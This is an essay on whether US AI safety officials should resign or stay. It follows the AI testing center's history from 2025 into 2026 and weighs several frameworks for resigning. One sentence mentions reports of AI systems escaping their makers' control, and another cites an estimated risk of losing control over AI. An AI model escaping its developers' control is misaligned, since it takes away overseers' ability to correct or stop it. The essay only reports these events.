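In *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, the law professor Benjamin Davis uses Weisband and Franck's findings to argue against resigning in protest. He advises officials to leave quietly, or to object forcefully inside the government and accept dismissal. His example is Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, who told the Justice Department in January 2017 not to defend Trump's first travel ban. Trump fired her the same day. Davis points out that her memo remains the work of a sitting attorney general, unlike a resignation letter, which comes from someone who is leaving.

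The public can learn how strongly an official objected if she resigns, or how much the government wanted her gone if it fires her. CBS News reported in *Federal prosecutor fired after investigating ICE officer for civil rights offenses* that the Justice Department had fired a Minnesota prosecutor who was investigating an ICE officer for possible civil rights crimes. If he had resigned, readers could have wondered whether he was just tired of the job.

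However, an official who waits loses control of the timing. A manager can keep her in her job and give the disputed task to someone else, or fire her later for an unrelated reason. Waiting is most useful if she can keep doing good work in the meantime and has already put her objection in writing. An evaluator who would have to sign a false report next week can wait only if she is prepared to refuse.

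## What happened to US AI safety officials after January 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left on February 5, 2025, sixteen days after Trump's second inauguration. In her year as director, the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In a farewell message quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she called the institute's future "bright" and its mission "vital". Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but had left the institute in place without saying what he wanted from it.

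Kelly told the public nothing about the new administration in her cheerful message, though there was little to tell in early February. The testing agreements stayed in place after she left because the companies had made them with the office, not with her. An official who expects to leave soon may do more good by signing such agreements than by staying a few more weeks.

### Paris and the threatened firings

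The following week Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris. Two White House science officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, were due to go with him, but none of the institute's technical staff were, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*. Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety."

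A more serious threat emerged on February 19, when Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire as many as 500 probationary employees and had already told some of them. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation. The next day, Meyer wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

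The firings on March 3 were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 people, 42 of them from its semiconductor offices, and Axios (2025) found that none were technical staff. It is unclear how many people left the institute voluntarily that spring. Anyone who resigned in February because they expected the office to close would have given up a post that survived.

Nobody has explained publicly why the technical staff kept their jobs. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had told senators that NIST was "an essential hub of knowledge". Jim Secreto, who had worked for Lutnick's predecessor, told Axios that even a government that wants to change policy would do best to keep nonpartisan technical staff who can carry out the change. Another former Commerce official said that Lutnick could lose "a seat at the table" without them.

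### A new name and more work

In June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The center stayed inside NIST and became the industry's main point of contact in the government, according to slides that the agency's acting director presented that month (Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*).

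Dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name signaled a change of priorities, but was not purely hostile. It probably made the office easier to keep, because the new name no longer annoyed the president's supporters. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had planned a bill to rename the institute even before the threatened firings, and he later called for making the center permanent. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February.

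Those who stayed did a good deal of testing. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found security weaknesses, and in May 2026 it published another. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, though that total may include work from before 2025. The center also asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

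Developers often gave the center versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers could measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past them. Experts from other agencies took part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, so some of the results reached people outside the Commerce Department.

The DeepSeek reports might not have impressed the evaluator who wanted to test for loss of control. But the same staff also tested whether American models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and nuclear weapons, dangers a safety-minded official would want someone to measure.

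### The spring of 2026

The White House began to take such testing more seriously in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave only about 40 organizations access. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them.

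The people in charge had also changed. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation, left in late March. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took over his role and were more concerned about security than he had been. The center's staff did not cause the alarm over Mythos or Sacks's departure, but they were still there when the White House wanted to know what new models could do.

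Even so, the White House did not trust everyone with a background in AI safety. Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday, April 20, and was out by Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes the *Washington Post*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defense secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

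In a brief statement, a Commerce Department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. There was a reasonable argument for caution, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but governments often handle such conflicts by keeping an official out of particular decisions. Like the Republican experts who signed letters against Trump in 2016, Burns could not serve, whether or not he thought it was his duty.

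Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. On May 5, less than two weeks after Fall's selection, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. xAI had not signed up to help the institute under Biden. Fall can't have negotiated much of this in that time, so staff who were already there presumably did most of it.

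The center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's AI plan. All of these agreements were voluntary, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that companies hoped cooperation would spare them harsher measures. Still, government testers now had access to unreleased models from five of the leading American developers. This access is the best evidence that the officials who stayed had preserved something useful.

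The replacement argument is weak in this case, because Burns's successor did not wreck the office, at least in the first weeks.

### The order to stop publishing

Within a week of announcing the new agreements, the Commerce Department deleted the announcement from its website. Rozen (2026) reported the deletion in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* but could not get an explanation. Later in May, Trump postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have given federal agencies 90 days to test new models. On June 2 he signed a weaker version, which asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release.

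The order gave the main job, developing a classified process for measuring how well models could hack, to other agencies, namely the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the administration, describes CISA as "in tatters", with a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials gone. The government was therefore giving new testing duties to an agency that had lost much of its expertise, even though another office already did similar work and had kept its testers. Some administration officials reportedly made the same complaint.

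A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the halt was to last while the government put the new order into effect, and links it to worries that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would continue testing internally.

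Keeping some results secret is defensible, because a report that explains exactly which attack a model can carry out may help an attacker choose a model. But the center could have published a short verdict without the details, and this risk is a weak reason to withhold results on models that anyone can already download.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He praised its reports on DeepSeek because they helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The evaluator had regarded these comparisons as a distraction, but they had won the office a defender in the president's own party. The letter had no visible effect, and in August members of Congress were still asking why the reports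 had stopped.

### Two weeks without Anthropic's models

Days after news of the halt, the Commerce Department cited national security and imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were two of the world's most capable. It did so even though the administration had promised to free innovators from standards. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

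The dispute was partly about whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. Fall held technical meetings in Washington, while Commerce teams led discussions that also involved the NSA, the Treasury and Cairncross. Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that the center's researchers had tested both the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

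If that is accurate, the center's testers gave their department a result that favored lifting its own restrictions. They were useful here because they could quickly check a factual claim, and a good test can show that a model is safer than officials feared. But nobody has shown that the result decided the matter. A US official told Axios that Anthropic had come to understand that it needed to be on the government's side (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), which suggests that politics also played a part.

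### More officials leave

Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. He left six weeks after the news that the center had to stop publishing, but he gave no public reason, so the timing may be a coincidence. If he did object to the restriction, his silence wasted the credibility he would have had as this administration's own appointee.

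Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On November 9, sixteen weeks after Fall's resignation, Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026) reported that the post was still vacant. A future director thinking of leaving should therefore consider that nobody may replace them for months.

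The White House lost AI officials too. Krishnan, one of the two who had gone to Paris, left at the end of June without giving a reason. Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, also planned to leave, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his departure would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

Sacks had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump later asked for a report on AI risks. Sacks may therefore have lost little influence by leaving a full-time post. A safety-minded official who resigns in protest is unlikely to get a seat on such a council.

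### The president's tone shifts

On September 14 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). That month, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

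Trump's tone on AI regulation had changed more than his policy. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

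Around this time the center became CAISSI, a name that includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. In November two former government officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the two spoke anonymously to avoid causing trouble for current staff. The center had still not resumed publishing. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

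Critics fear the White House could now soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Defenders of the change think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both are plausible, because the official most able to act on a warning could also suppress it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said Trump would ensure continued American leadership.

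With a budget that small, each departure is a significant loss. If an experienced tester costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. Losing four would remove a tenth of the government's main civilian testing staff.

### Capacity or credibility?

One reading of this record is that the staff who stayed preserved expertise that the government later needed. The events of May and June 2026 support this reading. The center signed agreements with new companies, tested models before release and helped examine Anthropic's safeguards during an emergency. If most of the technical staff had resigned after Vance's speech in Paris, the government would have had to find new testers just as it began to worry about Mythos.

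The evidence from the fall is much weaker, so the strongest case for staying rests on what happened earlier. By the time the president's tone changed, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing, and other agencies were running the new testing process. The center's results may have influenced the White House privately, but there is no public evidence that they did.

On the second reading, the staff lent their credibility to an office that could no longer publish its own findings. The dispute over Anthropic's models shows how this could happen. The public heard the center's favorable verdict from the company it had tested, while the center was under orders not to publish. Suppose the center tests ten models and finds serious problems in three. If only the companies with good results disclose them, the public will hear seven favorable verdicts and no unfavorable ones.

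This problem began with the halt in June 2026, so it doesn't count against people who stayed in 2025. It also doesn't show that the private testing was useless, since an unpublished result can still lead a company to fix a flaw. The staff who remained probably did more good than harm up to June. Outsiders mostly can't see the facts needed to judge whether that has been true since.

| Evidence | If staff kept a useful capacity | If they mainly lent credibility |
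|---|---|---|
| What followed bad test results | Companies fixed flaws or delayed releases | Companies released the models unchanged |
| Drafts and final reports after White House review | Unwelcome findings remained | Officials softened or removed them |
| The new classified testing process | Other agencies relied on the center's staff and methods | Other agencies ignored them |
| What companies said about their results | Their statements matched the full results | They mentioned only the good parts |

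A fixed flaw would be convincing evidence only if the company had not already found it. The date of the center's report and the company's records from that week would usually show whether it had.

The administration holds much of this evidence and has been reluctant to share even its testing rules. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, despite an agreement in a public records lawsuit, it declined to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy, the group Erica Newland joined after leaving the Justice Department, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A congressional committee could ask for the test results in private, which would meet the government's concern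 about helping attackers.

The center's own reports could also provide some evidence of its independence if the White House let it publish again. Another critical report on a Chinese model would add little, because the administration has reason to welcome one. If the center reported a serious flaw in an American company's model before the company announced it, that would be much stronger evidence that the center had not become a source of reassurance.

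## Keeping AI safety expertise when officials leave

The best argument for having stayed at the AI testing center in 2025 is that a year later the government needed people who could test new models. That argument is weaker if the testers could have kept up their expertise elsewhere and returned when the government wanted them. But an official who resigns loses much of what makes her skills useful, because it belongs to the office.

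### What an evaluator can take with her

| | Does it leave with her? | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing skill | Yes | Fades without new models to practice on |
| Published methods | Yes | Anyone can use them |
| Contacts | Mostly | People change jobs |
| Knowledge of how decisions are made | For a while | Goes out of date |
| Classified access | No | A new employer can sometimes get a clearance restored within two years |
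| Testing agreements | No | They stay with the office |
| Legal authority | No | It stays with the post |

An outside evaluator can test whether a model will answer a question about building a nuclear weapon, but she may need classified knowledge to tell whether the answer is right. Without a testing agreement, she may also have to wait until the model is on sale, too late for a warning to delay its release.

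The center could not block a model, so an evaluator who leaves gives up less legal power than a bank examiner would.

A former official's knowledge of how decisions are made may be worth more than she realizes, but it goes out of date. If a third of the officials she dealt with change jobs each year, she will know two-thirds of the people in those posts after one year and fewer than a third after three.

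The law also limits how she can use her contacts. Former federal employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter they personally handled in office, such as a contract. An evaluator who negotiated the center's agreement with a company could join that company, but she could not represent it in later talks with the government about the same agreement.

### Keeping knowledge inside the government

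Officials can preserve some of what they know by writing it down. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), completed in July 2026, is the first guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The United States is a member, so the network could preserve some of what American testers have learned even if their own office closed. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) also presented its newly released Engineering Playbook at the network's meeting in Seoul.

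Written methods seldom record why an office dropped an earlier test, or which company's engineers will admit that something went wrong. A successor learns these things more easily by working alongside the person who is leaving. The American center's recent directors had little chance to pass on what they knew, since Collin Burns was out within days and Chris Fall left after three months. Britain has managed this better. Henry de Zoete, who became director of its institute in August 2026, had helped set it up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

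An agency can also move work to an organization that is harder to disrupt. Contractors run the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, so the scientists there are not federal employees, and the mass firings of probationary staff in 2025 did not affect them, though a budget cut still could. The US institute tried something similar in February 2025 when it authorized the company Scale AI to test models on its behalf, using criteria that the two would develop together, as FedScoop reported. The arrangement may have protected the work from a hostile government, but the tester became less independent of the industry that June, when Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI.

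The White House planned a riskier change in October 2026. It wanted to move three of the center's senior officials to its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. White House staff turn over almost completely when a new president arrives, so if the three left no successors at the center, the next government could lose what they knew.

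Some people join the government intending to leave. Rob Reich, a political theorist, became a senior adviser to the institute in 2024 while on leave from Stanford, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Federal law lets universities lend staff to agencies for up to two years at a time. Someone who returns to such a job may be available to a later government, as William Ruckelshaus was when Reagan brought him back to the EPA. But an office that relies heavily on borrowed staff has to keep training replacements.

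### Where US AI officials went

Nobody seems to have published a full count of where departing officials went. Lawfare reported that the Biden administration had hired 250 AI specialists by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 others within a year. The center's staff were therefore a small part of the expertise at risk.

The best-known cases involve companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for socially beneficial uses of AI. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her as Head of Beneficial Deployments. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic.

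Others went to organizations that don't build models. Conrad Stosz, another former official of the center, joined Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI systems. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on managing AI risk, went to the Brookings Institution. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, left the White House in August 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, as Meyer notes. That body coordinates the private groups that write many American technical standards, so she still had a say in how industries agree on them.

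None of these people went to work for Congress or a state government, though both would benefit from their expertise. A congressional committee can demand documents that a think tank can only request, but it has few technical posts. The moves show where expertise goes, but they are little help in estimating how many people left in protest, because most came with no public complaint about the new administration.

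Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety under Biden, stayed on as a senior adviser under Trump. While still in government, he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, where he had once led alignment research, in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation said he would take no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluation in his government role. Evaluating models had been a large part of his work for the center, so the new post made him much less useful to the government. By November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, described Christiano's work at the institute as a past job.

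Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks the danger from AI is close. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it a good deal. This is the same argument made for officials who stay in government as internal guardrails, and it faces the same objection, that his reputation may reassure people more than his influence warrants. He seems to have anticipated this, since he wrote that joining was not an endorsement and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior they can verify.

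### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is the closest match to the American center for someone who wants to keep testing models for a government. It had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million in government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It was the only government body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. It also survived a change of government in 2024 and later the abolition of the department that housed it.

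Some Americans work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Xander Davies, who leads a team there that tries to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. No prominent US official is known to have joined it. Moving a family to London is hard, and applicants for British security vetting normally need several years' residence in the UK.

UK AISI cannot regulate companies or make the US government do anything, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. But Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the UK and US governments have committed to closer cooperation between their testing bodies. An American working at UK AISI might therefore still share new methods with former colleagues in Washington.

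Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, recently announced that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit in California. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls his earlier belief that most useful technical safety research had to happen inside AI companies "a bad take". Some work needs a company's access, such as large-scale training or a full view of the newest model's internal workings, but he thinks companies explore only a narrow range of approaches and independent researchers can try others. He still thinks government matters. Within days of joining the institute, he was helping to word the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, which would have been much harder from a nonprofit.

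### Expertise that moved outside government

The US Congress once had its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. The office wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from missile defense to genetic testing, before a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995. Princeton University put the reports online, where anyone can still read them. But the office's staff could no longer help committees think through new bills, and no outside group took over that role.

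Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it only had to fund the office to revive it. Supporters tried repeatedly, but the House voted down one attempt in 2018, and the final budget left out $6 million that a House committee approved in 2019. Also in 2019, the Government Accountability Office set up a larger science and technology team that now does some of the same work. Congress therefore regained part of the function after 24 years, with mostly different people doing the work.

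Volunteers had more success saving data. Weeks after the 2016 election, researchers and librarians began copying federal environmental websites in case the first Trump administration deleted them. It deleted less than they had feared, though it changed many pages. When the EPA took down EJScreen, a map of pollution and poverty, in February 2025, volunteers soon had a working copy online. But volunteers can't replace the government's monitoring stations, so such copies become less useful as their data ages.

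An expert's departure from government helped one federal database survive. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its list of disasters costing at least a billion dollars in May 2025. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had run the list, and relaunched it that October. He could get most of the data he needed without a government job. AI evaluators could also continue their work outside government if they test models already on the market, but not if they test unreleased ones.

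Official judgments are harder to replace than data. In April 2025 the administration dismissed nearly 400 scientists who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, which is required by law. Two scientific societies invited them to publish their research in a special collection, but said this would not replace the assessment. In September the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. The EPA still repealed its own finding that these gases cause harm the following February. Researchers still had their expertise and could inform the public and the courts, but they had not changed the agency's decision.

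Outside groups had much more influence over vaccines. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own recommendations, and a project at the University of Minnesota reviewed the evidence. Several states said they would rely on such sources, and the main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep covering the previously recommended vaccines through 2026. California changed its law so that insurers must cover the vaccines its own health department recommends. The state also hired Susan Monarez, the ousted director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Debra Houry, who had resigned over Monarez's removal.

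The pediatricians probably did better than the climate scientists because doctors, insurers and states could act on the pediatricians' advice without federal permission. But a federal program that buys vaccines for about half of American children still depends on the official committee.

### What state AI laws offer

Two states could do for AI what California did for vaccines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Someone has to judge whether those summaries make sense, and a former federal evaluator would be well qualified.

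New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, so it may suit a former official even better.

Neither law gives a state the right to test a model before its release, so an evaluator would read companies' reports instead of running her own tests. States also have no classified weapons information to check the answers against. The jobs may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

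California's law also helps former officials who join companies. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. So an evaluator at a California company could have better protection for some disclosures than she had as a probationary federal employee.

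### The trouble with joining a company

Companies are best able to replace what an evaluator loses by leaving government. They have the newest models, and Anthropic advertises that its research institute has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". They also pay far more. Most staff at Britain's institute can earn no more than £145,000 (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times.

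But a company job can make it harder to return to government. The White House removed Burns partly because he had worked at Anthropic, and David Sacks had complained publicly that the company was hiring Biden's former AI officials. People worried about AI may be equally suspicious of a regulator who still owns shares in a company she regulates. Both sides have a point, since a tester who expects to work for a company one day has a reason to go easy on it.

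Some people have given up large potential gains to reduce their conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded Britain's institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, so anyone who sold at the earlier price missed a roughly 225-fold rise in the company's value, though new shares would have diluted the stake. Few governments can expect that of everyone they hire. Barring officials from working on a former employer's models costs them less, but the office then loses their expertise on the models they know best.

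Whether the company job is worth this depends on how much good she could do by returning. Suppose that over the next few years she would do 8 units of good at a company and 5 at a nonprofit. Suppose also that there is a one in three chance that a later government will want experienced testers, and that such a government would be 40 percent likely to rehire her from the company and 80 percent likely to rehire her from the nonprofit. Choosing the nonprofit then raises her chance of returning by about 13 percentage points. This outweighs the 3 units she gives up only if she would do more than 22.5 units of good after returning. She might do that much if she led the office, but probably not if she were one of 40 testers.

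## Tests for deciding, applied to three AI posts

An evaluator chooses between a nonprofit and a company only after deciding to leave the government. Several writers have proposed tests for deciding whether to leave, with prosecutors, diplomats and White House staff in mind. Each test leaves out something an AI official needs to know.

### Dobel's three demands

The ethicist J. Patrick Dobel thinks officials must respect the law and the rules of their office, act on their own moral beliefs, and be effective, all at the same time. Being effective includes making small compromises for larger goals, so an official who quits at the first disagreement to keep a clean conscience fails the last requirement. But Dobel thinks officials who "have no power to act or speak and are ignored" probably abet harm and should leave.

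Steve Walker, an American diplomat, applied these demands to the case of Stephen Walker (no relation), who resigned from the State Department in August 1993 over the war in Bosnia. Stephen Walker, who handled Croatia, believed the Clinton administration was tolerating genocide by Bosnian Serb forces. He thought senior officials were at best evasive with Congress and the public, though he did not think they had broken American law. He knew that diplomats agree to defend policies they dislike, so he stayed even after two colleagues resigned that month. But he had little influence. Twelve diplomats had formally dissented in April without changing the policy, and senior officials had shut his office out because they suspected it of leaking. On a Friday evening, a superior told him that the United States would press the Bosnian Muslims to accept a partition plan drafted by Serbia's president,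 and he would have to help. He resigned the following Monday.

Steve Walker concludes that the loss of effectiveness was the deciding factor. The timing suggests otherwise, because Stephen Walker had known for months that the dissent had failed and left only when he received an instruction he found abhorrent. Dobel gives no rule for weighing his three demands, so two people can apply them to the same resignation and disagree about what justified it. The demands also don't cover who would take over the post.

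### Red lines and the letter in the drawer

Wittes advised people joining the Justice Department to decide beforehand which orders they would refuse, and to resign publicly as soon as they received one. Laura Rosenberger, whose advice Clark also reviews, told officials to write down their red lines and remind themselves of them every day. With a written record, an official can compare what she accepts now with what she thought acceptable before she had colleagues to please.

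A young lawyer with a job offer from the department had objected to Wittes that few people would notice if somebody so junior resigned. Wittes answered that he would still rather have every office staffed with young lawyers who would quit if asked to do something improper. This is a good reason to take the job, but it doesn't explain why a junior lawyer should resign publicly. Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) argues that prosecutors in the Eric Adams case could have refused quietly if they cared only about their own integrity, so their public letters must have been meant to blow the whistle. An official with nothing to reveal may be able to satisfy her conscience by quietly refusing the task.

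Eliot Cohen, like Susan Hennessey, wanted appointees to keep a signed but undated resignation letter in their desks. He published this advice on November 10, 2016, and retracted it on November 15. Salon (2016) reports that in between, a friend close to Trump's team asked him to suggest people who might serve, then sent him an email "seething with anger" at Republicans who had opposed Trump. Cohen now thought that anyone who joined early would run a high risk of compromising their integrity. The conservative scholar Yuval Levin replied in National Review's *Conservatives and the Trump Transition* that it was far too early to judge a team barely a week into its hiring. He added that if everyone with doubts stayed away, the team would become more insular.

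Cohen changed his mind because of how the team behaved, before anyone had given an improper order. An undated letter is little help in responding to such behavior, because it doesn't settle when to resign. Writing a resignation letter can even make staying easier. General Milley wrote a fierce one in June 2020 and never sent it, and the Carnegie Council notes that people sometimes write such letters to vent before getting on with the job. But Cohen's first advice may have been better than he thought. In 2019 he told Harshaw, in *Can Republican Intellectuals Survive the Age of Trump?*, that some people had served admirably, "although all the ones that I've known have quit."

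### Tabarrok's four questions

In Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok suggests that officials consider four questions. On complicity, he asks whether they are under orders to do wrong or only to stop doing right, which is usually a lesser offense. On voice, he asks what specifically they could block, document or take to a higher authority. On timing, he asks whether things could change soon or whether the institution is lost. On self-discipline, he asks whether they will name their limits now and keep to them.

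These questions are more practical than Dobel's demands. The question about voice is especially practical because an official can't answer it with "I might be useful." But Tabarrok does not ask whether the government is entitled to make the decision the official dislikes, or what good the official could do in another job.

### An evaluator who may not publish

Suppose a career evaluator at CAISSI finds that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Her manager, citing the halt on publishing, tells her the center will not release the result. No law requires the center to publish this result, and the company and two other agencies still receive it.

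She can meet all of Dobel's demands by staying. The instruction is lawful, keeping quiet is not lying, and the company may fix the flaw. Tabarrok's questions also favor staying, since her manager has only told her to stop doing something useful, and she can still document the danger and report it above her manager.

Whether her red lines would have made her resign depends on what she wrote down. If she had decided in January 2025 to resign when she could no longer publish, she would have left in June 2026, just as the center's testers were about to help examine Anthropic's safeguards. If her only red line had been signing a false result, she could have stayed. She would do better to reserve red lines for things she will never do herself, and to treat other changes as reasons to review her position on a fixed date. If, by that date, the company has released the model unchanged and neither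 agency has asked about the result, she has much less reason to stay.

Her silence could also mislead people. *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that officials can do harm by implying that the government is managing AI's risks when it isn't. She could ask her superiors to let the center state publicly that testing a model does not mean approving it.

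### An appointee who must defend the policy

Suppose a political appointee at the Commerce Department helped design mandatory tests for new models. The White House then makes the tests voluntary and wants him to defend the change before a Senate committee.

Cohen told Harshaw that an appointee is "a personal representative of the president", which he thought was a reason not to work for Trump. Levin thinks presidents may reasonably want appointees who share their vision. The two men disagreed about joining the administration, but both views imply that an appointee who has stopped believing in a policy is the wrong person to speak for it. The replacement argument also does little to justify his staying, because the White House can easily find another spokesman.

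He has more influence than the evaluator. 80,000 Hours thinks appointees generally have more impact than civil servants because appointees shape strategy. That influence is a good reason to stay if he can name something he expects to win, such as keeping the biological tests mandatory. He can then truthfully tell the senators that the president has chosen voluntary testing, and give the president's reasons.

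But if the White House wants him to say that voluntary tests will catch every serious danger, and he knows they won't, he should refuse. Lying to the committee would fail Dobel's legal and moral demands, make him complicit in Tabarrok's more serious sense, and cross any sensible red line. If the White House insists, he should resign and explain why. Clark quotes Richard Kohn's advice to find out before taking a job how far you would have to defend the administration in public, and he could have avoided some of this by following it.

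### A specialist whose advice nobody takes

An export-control specialist at the Commerce Department has written ten memos about how Chinese companies get around limits on buying advanced chips. Her superiors thank her but change nothing. If she leaves, a hiring freeze will keep her post empty.

She should resign by Dobel's standard of effectiveness, but she can stay by Wittes's standard, since nobody has asked her to do anything improper. The answers to Tabarrok's questions are mixed, because she has little voice but is hardly complicit. The empty post is a reason to stay, but how strong a reason depends on the rest of her job.

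Suppose she also reviews 400 export license applications a year and finds serious problems in 12 of them. If she left, her colleagues would take over the applications and catch 9 of the 12, so her reviews prevent three bad decisions a year, however little attention her memos get. An empty post could let many more bad sales through if the agency automatically approves applications that nobody has reviewed by a deadline, but it would mostly cause delays if chips cannot ship until somebody signs.

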